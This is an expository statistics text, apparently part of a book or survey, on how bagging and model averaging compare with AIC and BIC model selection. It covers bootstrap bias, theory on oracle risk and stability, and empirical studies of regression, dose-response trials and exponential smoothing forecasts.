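Model selection usually involves a jump between zero and an estimated value. In large samples, a resample's estimate is z + e, where e is a standard normal variable. The selection rule replaces this estimate with zero whenever it lies between −c and c. The bagged estimate is therefore z minus the average amount that the rule removes. With φ for the standard normal density, Bühlmann and Yu obtain

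bagged estimate = z − {z[Φ(c − z) − Φ(−c − z)] − φ(c − z) + φ(−c − z)}

The next table evaluates this formula at AIC's threshold and at BIC's threshold for 150 observations. All estimates are in standard errors.

| Estimate z | After AIC | After bagged AIC | After BIC | After bagged BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.78 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.94 | 3 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5 | 4.99 |

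Bagging replaces the jump with a smooth curve. It partly restores an estimate that the rule drops, shrinks one that the rule barely keeps, and hardly changes a large one. With bagging, the AIC estimate rises from 1.09 to 1.12 when z moves from 1.40 to 1.43.

The shop's trend has a z of 2. If we leave out the autoregression, selecting by AIC gives a forecast of 106 units and selecting by BIC gives 100. Bagging changes these forecasts to about 105.3 and 103.6, so the gap falls from 6 units to about 1.7.

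Bagged AIC gives a steeper trend than AIC weights do. AIC selects the trend in 72% of resamples, which is close to the trend's AIC weight of 73% when the constant mean is the only other model. But AIC tends to select the trend in resamples where the slope is steep, so the slopes it selects average 2.46 standard errors, compared with the original estimate of 2. Bagging therefore gives a slope of 1.78 standard errors, while weighting the original estimate by 73% would give 1.46.

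Whether the smoother estimate is more accurate depends on the true coefficient. Bühlmann and Yu calculated the error for a threshold of 1.96, the cutoff for a significance test at the 5% level. Bagging reduced the error substantially when the true coefficient was between 1 and 3 standard errors, and increased it slightly when the coefficient was zero. The same calculation for AIC and BIC gives the expected squared errors below, in units of the squared standard error, so always keeping the coefficient would give an error of 1.

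| True coefficient, in standard errors | AIC | Bagged AIC | BIC, 150 observations | Bagged BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 1.24 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.16 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 2.56 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.15 |

At two standard errors, bagging removes 30% of AIC's error and 46% of BIC's. BIC gains more because its jump is larger. Both bagged rules still do worse in that row than always keeping the coefficient.

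The shop would hardly notice these gains. One squared standard error is 9 squared units, so in the same row bagging reduces the expected squared error by 4.4 squared units for AIC and 12 for BIC. The totals are about 459 and 470, of which 441 is noise, so the reductions are 1.0% and 2.6%. The claim that bagging adds little is therefore true of the total error when a noisy series depends on one doubtful coefficient, but not of the part that selection causes.

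The reductions in error from bagging add up when there are many doubtful coefficients. Bühlmann and Yu show that with uncorrelated variables, the total error is the sum of the separate errors. Suppose there are 60 observations and 30 such variables, each with a true coefficient of two standard errors. By the same formula, which is only a rough guide in a sample this small, bagging AIC would reduce the expected squared error by about 24% of the noise variance, or 13% of the total expected squared error.

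### Why resamples favour larger models

The bootstrap is partly responsible for bagging's loss when the true coefficient is zero. Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2014) explain in *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* that a bootstrap sample exaggerates the evidence for a useless parameter. Even if the true coefficient is zero, its estimate in the original data almost never is, and the estimates from the resamples scatter around that estimate rather than around zero.

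The size of the effect follows from adding two variances. The original z varies around its true value with a variance of 1. The z from a resample varies around the original z, again with a variance of about 1. Over many data sets, the resampled z therefore has a variance of 2. If the true coefficient is zero, the probability that a resampled z is beyond the threshold c is

2 × (1 − Φ(c/√2))

For AIC, c is √2, so the probability is that of a standard normal variable lying more than 1 from zero.

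| Rule | Keeps a useless coefficient in the original data | Keeps it in a bootstrap sample |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 15.7% | 31.7% |
| BIC, 150 observations | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| BIC, 10,000 observations | 0.2% | 3.2% |

BIC's rate still falls to zero as the sample grows, but much more slowly. Janitza and colleagues checked the theory with 500,000 simulated data sets of 100,000 observations each, in which the variable had no effect. The mean likelihood-ratio statistic was 1.00 in the original data and 2.00 in the bootstrap samples.

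They describe a correction by Steck and Jaakkola that raises AIC's penalty from 2 to 3 per parameter on bootstrap samples. This makes up for the average overstatement of fit, but AIC would still keep a useless coefficient in 22% of resamples. Restoring the original 15.7% would take a penalty of 4, because the resampled statistic is on average twice as large. A higher penalty improves the bagged forecast when the coefficient is zero but worsens it when there is a moderate effect, as the columns for bagged AIC and bagged BIC show.

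Another remedy is subsampling, which means drawing only some of the observations, without replacement. A subsample of 95 of the shop's weeks is a smaller sample from the same process, so z has its usual variance of 1 and AIC keeps a useless coefficient at its usual rate. However, real effects are harder to detect in a smaller sample.

De Bin, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *Subsampling versus bootstrapping in resampling-based model selection for multivariable regression*, compared the two methods on real data and on 1,000 simulated data sets. They modelled the simulations on lung measurements from 496 schoolchildren, with 6 variables that affected the outcome and 19 that did not. They report some advantages for subsampling, but they were mainly interested in finding the relevant variables, not in prediction. For prediction, Bühlmann and Yu found that averaging over subsamples is about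 as accurate as bagging and takes less computing.

### When AIC and BIC choose differently

For two nested models that differ by one parameter, AIC and BIC disagree only when λ lies between their thresholds of 2 and log n. When they disagree, AIC selects the larger model if there are eight or more observations.

AIC and BIC often disagree when the true effect is moderate. With 150 observations, they select different models in 13% of samples if the true coefficient is zero, 24% if it is one standard error, 32% if it is two, and 17% if it is three. At four standard errors they disagree in only 3% of samples, because both nearly always keep the coefficient.

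When AIC and BIC disagree about a coefficient, their predictions differ by exactly that coefficient's contribution. For BIC to exclude the coefficient, its z-statistic must be below √(log n). Its standard error shrinks as 1/√n, so for a typical observation the predictions differ by at most √(log n/n) noise standard deviations.

| Observations | AIC and BIC disagree when λ is between | Largest difference in predictions, in noise standard deviations | Its square, as a share of the noise variance |
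|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2 and 5.0 | 0.18 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 2 and 6.9 | 0.08 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 2 and 9.2 | 0.03 | 0.1% |

The shop's forecasts can differ by more than this, up to 6.7 units (0.32 standard deviations), because they extend the trend past the end of the record, where an error in the slope matters most.

These differences are small compared with the noise but not with the estimation error. The squared difference between the two predictions can be as large as log n times the squared standard error, or about 5 times for 150 observations and 9 times for 10,000. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) notes that BIC usually finds the true model eventually, whereas AIC often does not but typically predicts better. In many such cases, AIC's predictions improve at the best possible rate as data accumulate, while BIC is only known to come within a factor of order log n of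 that rate.

### Guarantees for bagged predictions and chosen models

Bagging can make any procedure more stable, including one with large jumps. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved a guarantee that requires only that the predictions stay within a fixed range. Delete one of the n observations at random and compare the bagged predictions before and after. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, restate the result as a bound on the mean squared change, for predictions between 0 and 1 and an unlimited number of resamples:

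mean squared change ≤ p / [4(n − 1)(1 − p)]

where p is the probability that a resample contains a given observation. For ordinary bootstrap samples of 150 observations, p is 63% and the bound is 0.0029. The typical change is therefore at most 5.4% of the range. If every resample's forecast for the shop lies between 95 and 115 units, deleting a random week typically changes the bagged forecast by no more than about 1.1 units.

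The guarantee holds however the data arose, so it covers time series as well as independent observations. Soloff and colleagues also show that no general bound could be much tighter. But the guarantee applies to the average over deleted observations, not to the most influential one. For some procedures, deleting that observation can change the bagged prediction by a fraction p of the range, which is 63% with ordinary bootstrap samples.

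Barber and Samworth extend the theory to other ways of averaging, such as adding random noise to the data, and to other disturbances, such as corrupted or missing values. They point out that stability alone is easy to achieve, because a procedure that always returns the same number is perfectly stable. It is still an open question how much a given method of averaging must depart from the original procedure to become stable.

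Simulations in Breiman's article on instability show that the method of averaging matters. Using 60 observations and 30 variables, Breiman measured how much accuracy subset selection lost from having to estimate the best number of variables. Summed over the 60 observations, the loss was 10.5 times the noise variance. Averaging over fits that each left out ten observations reduced it to 7.1, and averaging over fits with random noise added to the outcomes reduced it to 4.9. Ridge regression without averaging lost 3.6.

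A forecast may also depend on which variables are available for selection. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, measure how much a prediction changes when one variable is removed. They study procedures that consider only a random subset of the variables at each step, including a version of forward selection, which adds variables one at a time. Averaging many such runs makes the predictions less sensitive to the loss of a variable, and the guarantee is stronger when each step considers fewer variables.

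None of these results makes the choice of a single model stable. Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2025) show in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* that bagging produces stable selection frequencies, but a tiny change can still reverse the order of two models with nearly equal frequencies. Their alternative, the inflated argmax, returns every model that a small change in the frequencies could put clearly in first place, so it selects several models unless there is a clear winner.

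They tested this on measurements of 11 proteins in 759 cells, where each candidate model was a network of links between the proteins. Without bagging, deleting one cell changed the selected network 45% of the time. Choosing the network that appeared most often in 10,000 subsamples reduced this to 11%. The two leading networks differed by one link and appeared in 9.3% and 8.5% of the subsamples. The new method returned 1.58 networks on average, and deleting one cell replaced its entire selection in only 0.8% of cases.

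## How much averaging can gain over picking one model

Averaging nested regression models can remove at most half of the error that the best single model would make, not counting noise in the outcome. The reduction approaches half only when most of that error comes from effects about as large as their own standard errors. Both statements are about oracle risk, the lowest expected squared error someone could achieve if they already knew the best model or the best weights.

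### From unstable choices to oracle risks

Yang (2003), in *Regression with Multiple Candidate Models*, used simulations to compare selection by AIC and BIC with Bayesian averaging and another way of mixing models. Yuan and Yang (2005), in *Combining linear regression models*, then looked for a way to decide from the data whether to select one model or combine several. They proposed perturbing the sample, repeating the selection and measuring how much the estimates change. In their simulations, combining gave better estimates when this instability was high, and they turned the measure into a rule of thumb for choosing between the two approaches.

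High instability means the choice of model is doubtful, but it doesn't measure how much the best average would gain. For six averaging methods, including stacking, Bayesian model averaging and bagging, Le and Clarke give conditions under which the average does at least as well as every member model in large samples.

One of the six is Mallows averaging, which chooses the weights that minimise

squared residuals of the average + 2σ² × weighted mean number of parameters

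where σ² is the noise variance. Since selection is a special case of averaging, the best weights can't do worse than the best model. Under Le and Clarke's conditions, the estimated weights converge to the best ones. Their theorem rules out a loss in the limit, but the gain it guarantees may be zero.

Peng and Yang (2022), in *On improvability of model selection by model averaging*, showed that averaging can significantly improve even on the best candidate when the candidates are nested and averaging has no advantage in reducing bias. Statisticians had long known that AIC is efficient under suitable conditions, meaning that its risk approaches that of the best candidate as data accumulate, and many took this to be the best possible performance.

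*From Model Selection to Model Averaging* (Xu and Zhang, 2022) extended the comparison to correlated variables, irrelevant variables, and noise that is correlated over time or has a changing variance. Cui and Yang then worked out what determines the size of the gain.

### One component at a time

Cui and Yang put p explanatory variables in a fixed order, and their mth candidate model uses the first m. They split the true relationship into p uncorrelated components, each representing what one variable adds to those before it. A model's risk is then the sum of the components' separate contributions.

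Risks below are in units of σ²/n, the cost of estimating one component, unless stated otherwise. Write s for a component's true squared size in that unit, so that √s is the true coefficient in standard errors. Including the component costs 1 and omitting it costs s, so the best selection pays

min(s, 1)

An average can include part of a component. If the models that contain it have a total weight of γ, the average multiplies its estimate by γ. The squared bias is then (1 − γ)²s and the variance is γ². Their sum is smallest at γ = s/(1 + s), where it equals

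s/(1 + s)

| s | True coefficient, in standard errors | Best selection | Best averaging | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 9 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1% |

Averaging gains the most over picking one model when the models with and without the component forecast equally badly. Similarly, in the earlier example with two fixed predictions, the gain was largest when the predictions disagreed moderately.

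A single set of weights can give many components their best γ at once, provided that the variables are ordered from strongest to weakest. Suppose four components have s of 100, 9, 1 and 0.1. Every candidate model includes the first component, so its γ is 1. The best values for the others are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.09. Weights of 10%, 40%, 41% and 9% on the models with one, two, three and four variables produce these values. The best single model has three variables and a risk of 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.1. The best average has a risk of 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.09 = 2.49, which is 20% lower.

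### The limit of one half

No component can save more than half, and the first saves nothing because every candidate includes it. Cui and Yang conclude that with p nested models the relative gain is at most

(p − 1)/(2p)

which is 25% for two models, 45% for ten and never quite 50%. The gain reaches this limit if every component after the first has an s of 1.

These risks are averages over the data points used for fitting, so the gain for a single forecast can be larger than (p − 1)/(2p). When the shop's constant-mean and trend models were equally accurate for week 152, averaging them removed 38% of the error other than noise, because extrapolating increased the share of that error that came from the doubtful trend.

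Xu and Zhang also proved the limit of one half, assuming that the variables are ordered from most to least important. For nested models, they found that letting the weights sum to less or more than one brings no substantial benefit in large samples, because requiring a sum of one only fixes how much of the first model's variables the average includes. They also found that rounding these models' weights to multiples of 10% increases the average's risk by at most 5% of the best single model's risk.

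The limit cannot hold for all sets of candidates, because averaging ten unbiased forecasts with uncorrelated errors removes 90% of their error variance. *Non-nested least-squares model averaging* (2026), by Yang and a different Cui, covers regressions that are not nested. In one example, each model uses its own group of variables and captures a different part of the same signal. Averaging then reduces bias as well as variance, and the ratio of the average's risk to the best model's can fall to zero as the number of models grows. Bosen Cui and Yang also show that, with uncorrelated variables and some conditions on the size of the models, averaging ten well-chosen models comes within 10% of the risk from averaging every possible subset.

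### Which effects make the gain last

In large samples, the gain depends on the components near the noise level, those with s close to 1. Cui and Yang measure the share of the best single model's risk that comes from components with s between 1/c and c, for some fixed number c. The relative gain remains substantial as the sample grows if and only if this share stays above some positive level for at least one c. If the share goes to zero for every c, so does the relative gain.

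The percentage by which averaging reduces risk depends on the number of weak components as well as the number near the noise level. Suppose there are 10 strong components with s = 100, 100 components with s = 1, and 1,000 weak ones with s = 0.01. The best single model has a risk of 10 + 100 + 10 = 120, and the best average has a risk of 70, or 42% less. With 100,000 weak components instead of 1,000, the risks are 1,110 and 1,050, so averaging reduces risk by only 5%. Each weak component adds almost the same bias to both methods, so the saving from the 100 components with s = 1 becomes a much smaller share of the total risk.

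In earlier results by Peng and Yang and by Xu and Zhang, the gain depends on how quickly the coefficients shrink along the list. If the jth coefficient is proportional to 1/j, many components lie near the noise level at any sample size, and the gain approaches 21%. If it is proportional to 1/j², the gain approaches 17%. With exponential decay, only a few components are ever near the noise level, so the gain eventually vanishes, but slowly. For coefficients of e⁻ʲ and a noise variance of one, the gain is still 13% with 1,000 observations and 8% with a million.

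The forecaster also needs enough candidates. Xu and Zhang show that averaging has no real advantage in large samples when even the largest candidate is much smaller than the best model size. All the components in the candidate models are then strong, and most of the remaining error is bias that every candidate shares.

### Many different models with nearly equal risk

A forecaster who finds many models about equally good might expect averaging to help. For nested models, Cui and Yang show that it must help if these models differ enough in size. They consider all models whose risk is within a fraction ε of the best one's, and take an equal-weight average of the smallest and largest of them. If these two differ by K variables and the best model's risk is R, the relative gain from averaging is at least

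K/(2R) − ε

If two nested models are equally accurate but one has K more variables, those variables add K to the estimation variance, so they must also remove K of squared bias. The models' predictions therefore differ, and their expected disagreement under equal weights is K/2. By the identity for disagreement, averaging the models lowers their common risk by K/2.

If the best model has a risk of 60 and the models with 20 and 50 variables are both within 5% of it, averaging can reduce risk by at least 30/120 − 5% = 20%. If the near-best models differed by only three variables, the formula would not guarantee a gain, although there could still be one.

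Having many near-best models does not guarantee a large gain from averaging. In one of Cui and Yang's simulations, the number of exactly tied best models grew without limit while the gain went to zero, because the variables on which they differed accounted for a shrinking share of the risk. Near-best models are also hard to identify from data. Cui and Yang built lists that, with 95% confidence, contain only models within 5% of the best. In two of the three settings they plotted, these lists stayed empty.

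### A large gain from a bad ordering

A large relative gain may mean only that the candidates are poor. In an example from Cui and Yang, only one variable matters and the forecaster puts it last. With ten variables, for instance, the first nine components might have an s of zero and the tenth an s of 9.

| Order of the variables | Risk of the best single model | Risk of the best average | Relative gain |
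|---|---|---|---|
| Useful variable last | 10 | 5.5 | 45% |
| Useful variable first | 1 | 1 | 0% |

With the bad order, the forecaster must either leave out the useful variable, which adds 9 in bias, or include the eight useless variables between it and the first. The best average puts half the weight on the one-variable model and half on the full model. This gives the largest relative gain possible with ten models, but the risk is still 5.5 times that of a single model from the well-ordered list.

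Cui and Yang prove that ordering the components from strongest to weakest gives the lowest risk for both selection and averaging. Smaller mistakes in the order can raise the risk of averaging without raising that of selection. Take two components with s of 100 and 3, neither of them first on the list. The best selection includes both and has a risk of 2 in either order. In the right order, averaging has a risk of 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74. In the wrong order, matching that risk would require giving the earlier component less weight than the later one, which is impossible because every model with the later component also has the earlier one. The best average then gives both the same weight γ and has a risk of 1.96.

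### When the forecaster has to estimate the weights

Unlike the oracle, which knows every s, a forecaster sees only the estimated coefficients. Estimating weights adds error whenever forecasts are combined, but choosing a model from estimates adds error too. The next table compares averaging with selection for a single doubtful coefficient in a large sample. If the estimate is z standard errors from zero, Mallows averaging multiplies it by 1 − 1/z², or by zero if z² is below 1.

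| True coefficient, in standard errors | Best selection | AIC | Best averaging | Mallows averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.80 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 1.41 |

At one standard error, the oracle saves 50%, while Mallows averaging saves 28% compared with AIC. At three standard errors, Mallows averaging does worse than AIC because it still shrinks an estimate that AIC usually leaves unchanged. In this table, Mallows averaging beats the best single model only at one standard error, and AIC never does.

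A single weight is easier to estimate when it applies to a whole group of variables. Suppose K variables enter together and have a large total squared size S. The risk of Mallows averaging exceeds the risk of always including the group by about K(4 − K)/S. This excess is positive for a single variable and disappears at K = 4. With four or more variables in the group, averaging is never worse than always including them.

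With many components, averaging can keep its advantage even when the model choice and the weights are estimated from data. Xu and Zhang show that if a selection rule and an averaging rule each approach their own oracle's risk, the rules' risks differ by about as much as the oracles' do. They ran simulations with 1,000 repetitions and samples of 50 to 4,000 observations. AIC's disadvantage against Mallows averaging persisted when the coefficients shrank slowly, but became very small in large samples when they shrank fast. BIC fell further behind AIC as the sample grew when the coefficients shrank slowly, but sometimes matched it when they shrank fast.

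For models that are not nested, Bosen Cui and Yang developed a procedure that builds its own list of candidates. It fits models on one part of the data and uses the rest to test changes, such as adding, deleting or replacing a variable. After each change it re-estimates all the weights, and it keeps the model that most improves the average. On 26 of 32 real data sets, it had a lower mean squared error on test data than all six selection methods they tried. On data sets with many variables, the median reduction was 7.5% relative to the lasso, which shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero, and between 14% and 21% relative to the other five methods. Some of this improvement may come from the search for good candidates, which the other methods lacked.

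### Estimating the available gain from data

Cui and Yang also estimate how much averaging could gain in a particular data set. The obvious approach is to replace each s in the risk formula with the squared estimate z², but noise makes z² too large by 1 on average. They correct for this, so that an optional component with weight γ has an estimated risk of

(1 − γ)²z² + 2γ − 1

For any fixed γ, the expected value of this expression is the true risk, (1 − γ)²s + γ². The forecaster finds the lowest total among the single models and the lowest among the averages. The estimated gain is the percentage difference between them.

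The shop's trend has a z of 2. The first component adds 1 to the estimated risk of both the constant mean model and the trend model. Including the trend adds another 1, while omitting it adds 3, so the trend model is the better single model, with an estimated risk of 2. (In general, including a component gives a lower estimated risk when its z² exceeds 2, which is AIC's threshold.) The best average gives the trend a weight of 75% and has an estimated risk of 1.75, which is 12.5% lower.

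This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on one coefficient. The estimated gain would have been 25% if z had been 1.41, and less than 6% if it had been 3. Cui and Yang give confidence intervals that hold at any sample size when the noise is normally distributed. For the shop, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 25%, which covers every possible value for two nested models.

The method needs many components to be accurate. In simulations with 200 to 100,000 observations, the number of components grew with the sample and the typical error of the estimated gain generally fell. Having to estimate the noise variance made little difference. The intervals contained the true gain more often than the intended 95% of the time, but they could be too wide to be useful. When a long run of components averaged exactly the noise level, the intervals covered nearly the whole possible range.

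Cui and Yang then applied the estimate to the prices of 53,576 diamonds. They used part of the data to rank 23 variables, including weight, dimensions, cut and colour, by correlation with log price. The candidates were 24 nested models, starting with a constant and adding one variable at a time. For training samples of 500 to 25,000 diamonds, they compared Mallows averaging with selection by Mallows' C_p, a close relative of AIC, on the same test set, and repeated this 500 times.

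The median estimated gain fell steadily as the training sample grew. In the test, averaging had the lower mean error at every sample size, but its advantage also fell steadily and became negligible in the larger samples. The theory predicts this for a fixed list of variables, because each s grows in proportion to the sample size. A component at the noise level (s = 1) with 500 diamonds has an s of 50 with 25,000, and averaging then reduces its risk by only 2%.

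### Why tables of forecast errors show so little

Published comparisons usually report total squared error, which includes the noise in the outcome. Averaging reduces this error by at most half of σ²/n per component, while the noise adds σ² whatever the method. The next table shows the result for 150 observations when every component after the first is exactly at the noise level, the most favourable case for averaging.

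| Nested models | Reduction in the risk, leaving out noise | Reduction in total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 45% | 2.8% |
| 50 | 49% | 12.3% |

With ten models, the total expected squared error is 1.067σ² for selection and 1.037σ² for averaging. Averaging therefore removes almost half of the avoidable error but lowers the total by less than 3%. It reduces the total substantially only when there are many doubtful components relative to the number of observations.

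Noise also makes the gain hard to detect. In the ten-model case, the mean difference in squared error is 0.03σ², but the difference for a single forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.35σ². The mean difference would reach two standard errors only after about 530 independent forecasts, or ten years of weekly ones. In a test on one or two years of data, selection could easily beat averaging by chance.

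## What experiments with bagged AIC and BIC have found

In most published experiments, bagging a selection rule made its predictions more accurate. In a study of dose-response curves, bagging lowered the error of AIC by about 10% and that of BIC by about 15%, not counting error due to noise. In forecasts of 4,004 time series, it lowered the total error of an AIC-type rule by 1% to 5%. Averaging the same models with criterion-based weights usually gave most of this gain. In some settings, bagging made predictions worse.

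### Forward selection with few or many useful variables

Breiman simulated data sets of 60 observations with 30 correlated explanatory variables. He fitted models to each by forward selection, which adds the variable that most reduces the squared residuals at each step and so produces one model of each size. He repeated the selection on 50 resamples of each data set and averaged the predictions of the models of each size. He then compared the error of each average with that of the original model of the same size, over 250 data sets for each setting.

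The settings differed in how many variables affected the outcome. Together these variables explained about 75% of the variance in every setting, so each effect was smaller when more variables mattered. The table gives the coefficient sizes in standard errors, calculated as if the variables were uncorrelated.

| Variables with an effect | Size of their coefficients, in standard errors | Gain from bagging the best model size |
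|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.7 for all three | None |
| 15 | 6.5 for three, 2.9 for six, 0.7 for six | Substantial |
| 27 | 5.3 for three, 3.4 for six, 1.9 for six, 0.8 for six, 0.2 for six | Substantial |

This pattern fits the calculations for a single coefficient, since bagging helps most with coefficients of about one to three standard errors and the first setting has none of that size. Breiman's own explanation is that forward selection is nearly optimal when a few effects are large, and bagging cannot improve on a nearly optimal prediction.

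When bagging fails to improve a procedure, that is therefore weak evidence that the procedure is stable. Decision trees are unstable, but bagging only lowered their error rate on a set of diabetes records from 25.3% to 23.9%. Breiman suspected that little further improvement was possible, because the best of 22 methods in another comparison had an error rate of 22.3% on the same data. On records from the space shuttle, bagging cut the trees' error rate by 77%.

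In all three settings, bagging also made regressions less accurate once they included more than a certain number of variables. A regression that uses all 30 variables involves no selection, so bagging has no jumps to smooth. Resampling also reduces accuracy here, because a resample of 60 observations contains only about 38 different ones, which is few for estimating 30 coefficients.

Breiman's experiment is only indirect evidence about AIC and BIC, because it fixed the number of variables in each comparison, whereas AIC and BIC are also used to choose that number. The selected variables varied between resamples. A forecaster who uses AIC to search many subsets also has to choose which of many variables to include, but one who uses it to choose between a constant mean and a trend does not.

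The large gains for regression trees are a poor guide to what bagging can do for AIC or BIC. On Boston house prices, bagging reduced the trees' mean squared error from 20.0 to 11.6. A tree's prediction jumps at every split, while selecting between two nested regressions involves only one jump. A small change in the data can also move an early split in the tree and alter all the later ones.

### A direct test on dose-response curves

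Schorning and colleagues compared selection, criterion-based weights and bagging on the same simulated drug trials, using both AIC and BIC. They combined two trial sizes (150 and 250 patients), four sets of doses and five true dose-response curves into 40 scenarios, and simulated 1,000 trials for each. The candidate models were a straight line, a quadratic, an Emax curve and an S-shaped curve. The fifth true curve had its own mean at each dose, so no candidate matched it exactly. The trials were noisy. Individual patients' responses had a standard deviation of 2.1, while the largest drug effect was about 1.7.

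Each score is the squared error of the estimated effects divided by the error of whichever single candidate did best in that scenario. A score of 1 means doing as well as always using the best candidate. The table gives the average scores over the scenarios for the effects at nine doses and for the estimated target dose, which is the dose that improves on placebo by a chosen amount.

| Method | Effects, AIC | Effects, BIC | Target dose, AIC | Target dose, BIC |
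|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 1.35 | 1.46 | 1.70 | 2.35 |
| Criterion-based weights | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.54 | 1.88 |
| Bagging | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.44 |

These results contradict the claim that bagging adds little to AIC and BIC, at least when it is compared with selecting a single model. In estimates of the effects, AIC's error was 35% above the best candidate's, and bagging removed 40% of this excess. It removed 48% of BIC's excess. Selection also often missed the true curve, which AIC chose in 43% of trials on average and BIC in 34%.

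The claim is better supported when bagging is compared with averaging by AIC weights. Those weights had already reduced the score for the effects from 1.35 to 1.23, and bagging lowered it only to 1.21. Bagging improved more on BIC weights, probably because BIC often gave too much weight to the straight line. Schorning and colleagues found that BIC did either very well or very badly, depending on whether the straight line was the true model.

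Bagging helped most with estimating the target dose. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small change in its height greatly changes the dose that reaches a given effect, so choosing the wrong curve can cause a large error in the dose. But the scores for the target dose are less comparable than those for the effects, because the researchers left out trials in which the estimated dose fell outside the range tested, and they had to apply this rule differently to selection, weights and bagging.

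In one scenario, the true curve was an Emax curve and 250 patients each received one of seven doses. BIC scored 1.73 with selection, 1.48 with weights and 1.29 with bagging, where lower is better. Error variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of patients, so selection would have needed about 17% more patients to match the weights and 34% more to match bagging. When the true curve was a straight line, bagging did worse than the weights because resampling favours more complex models.

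These differences would barely matter to someone predicting a single patient's response. In a trial with 150 patients, a correct curve with three parameters has an expected squared error of about 0.09, while the noise variance is 4.5. Lowering the score from 1.35 to 1.21 would therefore reduce the total expected squared error by only about 0.3%.

### A very flexible candidate reverses the result for AIC

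Schorning and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a fifth candidate, which estimates a separate mean for each dose. It can fit any curve but needs one parameter per dose. The next table gives the scores for the effects at five doses.

| Method | AIC, four candidates | AIC, five candidates | BIC, four candidates | BIC, five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.54 | 1.55 |
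| Criterion-based weights | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Bagging | 1.21 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 1.30 |

Adding the flexible candidate turned bagged AIC from the best of the three AIC methods into the worst, while bagged BIC hardly changed. This happened because the bootstrap exaggerates the evidence for useless parameters, and the exaggeration adds up when a candidate has many of them. Suppose the true curve is a straight line and the trial uses nine doses. The flexible candidate then has seven useless parameters, and AIC prefers it to the straight line when the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 14. In large samples, this happens in 5% of original data sets but in 43% of bootstrap samples. For BIC with 150 patients, the threshold is 35, and only about 1% of bootstrap samples exceed it.

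The flexible candidate also made AIC weighting less accurate, but by less than it did bagging, because the weights use only the original data, in which the candidate's fit is less inflated. For the target dose, bagged AIC still had the best score of all the methods, 1.28 against 1.73 for selection. Bagging the same list of candidates can therefore harm estimates of one quantity and improve estimates of another.

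### Taking the median of the resamples

Breiman averaged the predictions from the resamples, whereas Schorning and colleagues took their median, which can give very different results. When AIC decides whether to keep a single coefficient, it either leaves the estimate alone or replaces it with zero. This never reverses the order of two estimates, so the resample with the median estimate before selection still has the median estimate afterwards. The median is then the same as AIC's original choice, so bagging has no effect.

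| Estimate, in standard errors | After AIC | Mean of the resamples | Median of the resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.78 | 2 |

For the shop's trend, whose estimate is two standard errors from zero, the mean would soften the decision, but the median would not change it. In the dose-finding study, the choice was among several curves of different shapes and depended on more than one number, so the median could still improve on selection, and the scores show that it did. We can't tell from the study how much would have been gained by using the mean, which is the version of bagging for which Breiman, and Bühlmann and Yu, worked out the theory.

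The trial of a drug for chronic lung disease shows that the choice of method can matter little when the models agree. AIC spread its weight over several curves, but those with the most weight fitted the data alike, so selection and averaging gave nearly the same result. The two differed more with BIC, which selected the straight line. That line seemed to overestimate the response to placebo, but the quadratic and Emax curves together had 41% of the weight and moved the average away from it.

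Schorning and colleagues used bagged AIC for their final analysis. They estimated that the highest dose, 100 mg, increased the volume of air a patient can breathe out in one second by 0.14 litres, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.22. For half that dose, they estimated an increase of 0.13 litres. Bagging is practical partly because the same resamples can be used to calculate these intervals, which account for uncertainty about which curve is right.

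### Bagging exponential smoothing

Time series are harder to resample because each value depends on earlier ones. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benítez (2014), in *Bagging Exponential Smoothing Methods using STL Decomposition and Box-Cox Transformation*, used this procedure:

1. Transform the series so that its fluctuations have a roughly constant size.
2. Split it into a trend, a seasonal pattern (if the data are monthly or quarterly) and a remainder.
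3. Draw blocks of consecutive values from the remainder at random and join them into a new remainder.
4. Add back the trend and the seasonal pattern, and undo the transformation.
5. Select an exponential smoothing model for the new series and forecast from it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, and average the forecasts from 30 series, one of which is the original.

For step 5 they used AICc, a version of AIC for small samples that multiplies the penalty by n/(n − k − 1). With 20 observations and five parameters, the penalty rises from 10 to 14.3. The models differ in whether they include a trend or a seasonal pattern, and in whether the trend, seasonal pattern and errors add to the level of the series or multiply it.

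They tested the procedure on 2,829 series from the M3 competition, which compared forecasting methods on business and economic data. The table gives the mean symmetric percentage error, which is the absolute error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the outcome. For the last two columns, they also applied the transformation from step 1 before fitting and allowed only models with additive components.

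| Series | AICc | Bagged AICc | AICc on transformed data | Bagged AICc on transformed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly (645) | 18.7 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 18.3 |
| Quarterly (756) | 9.8 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
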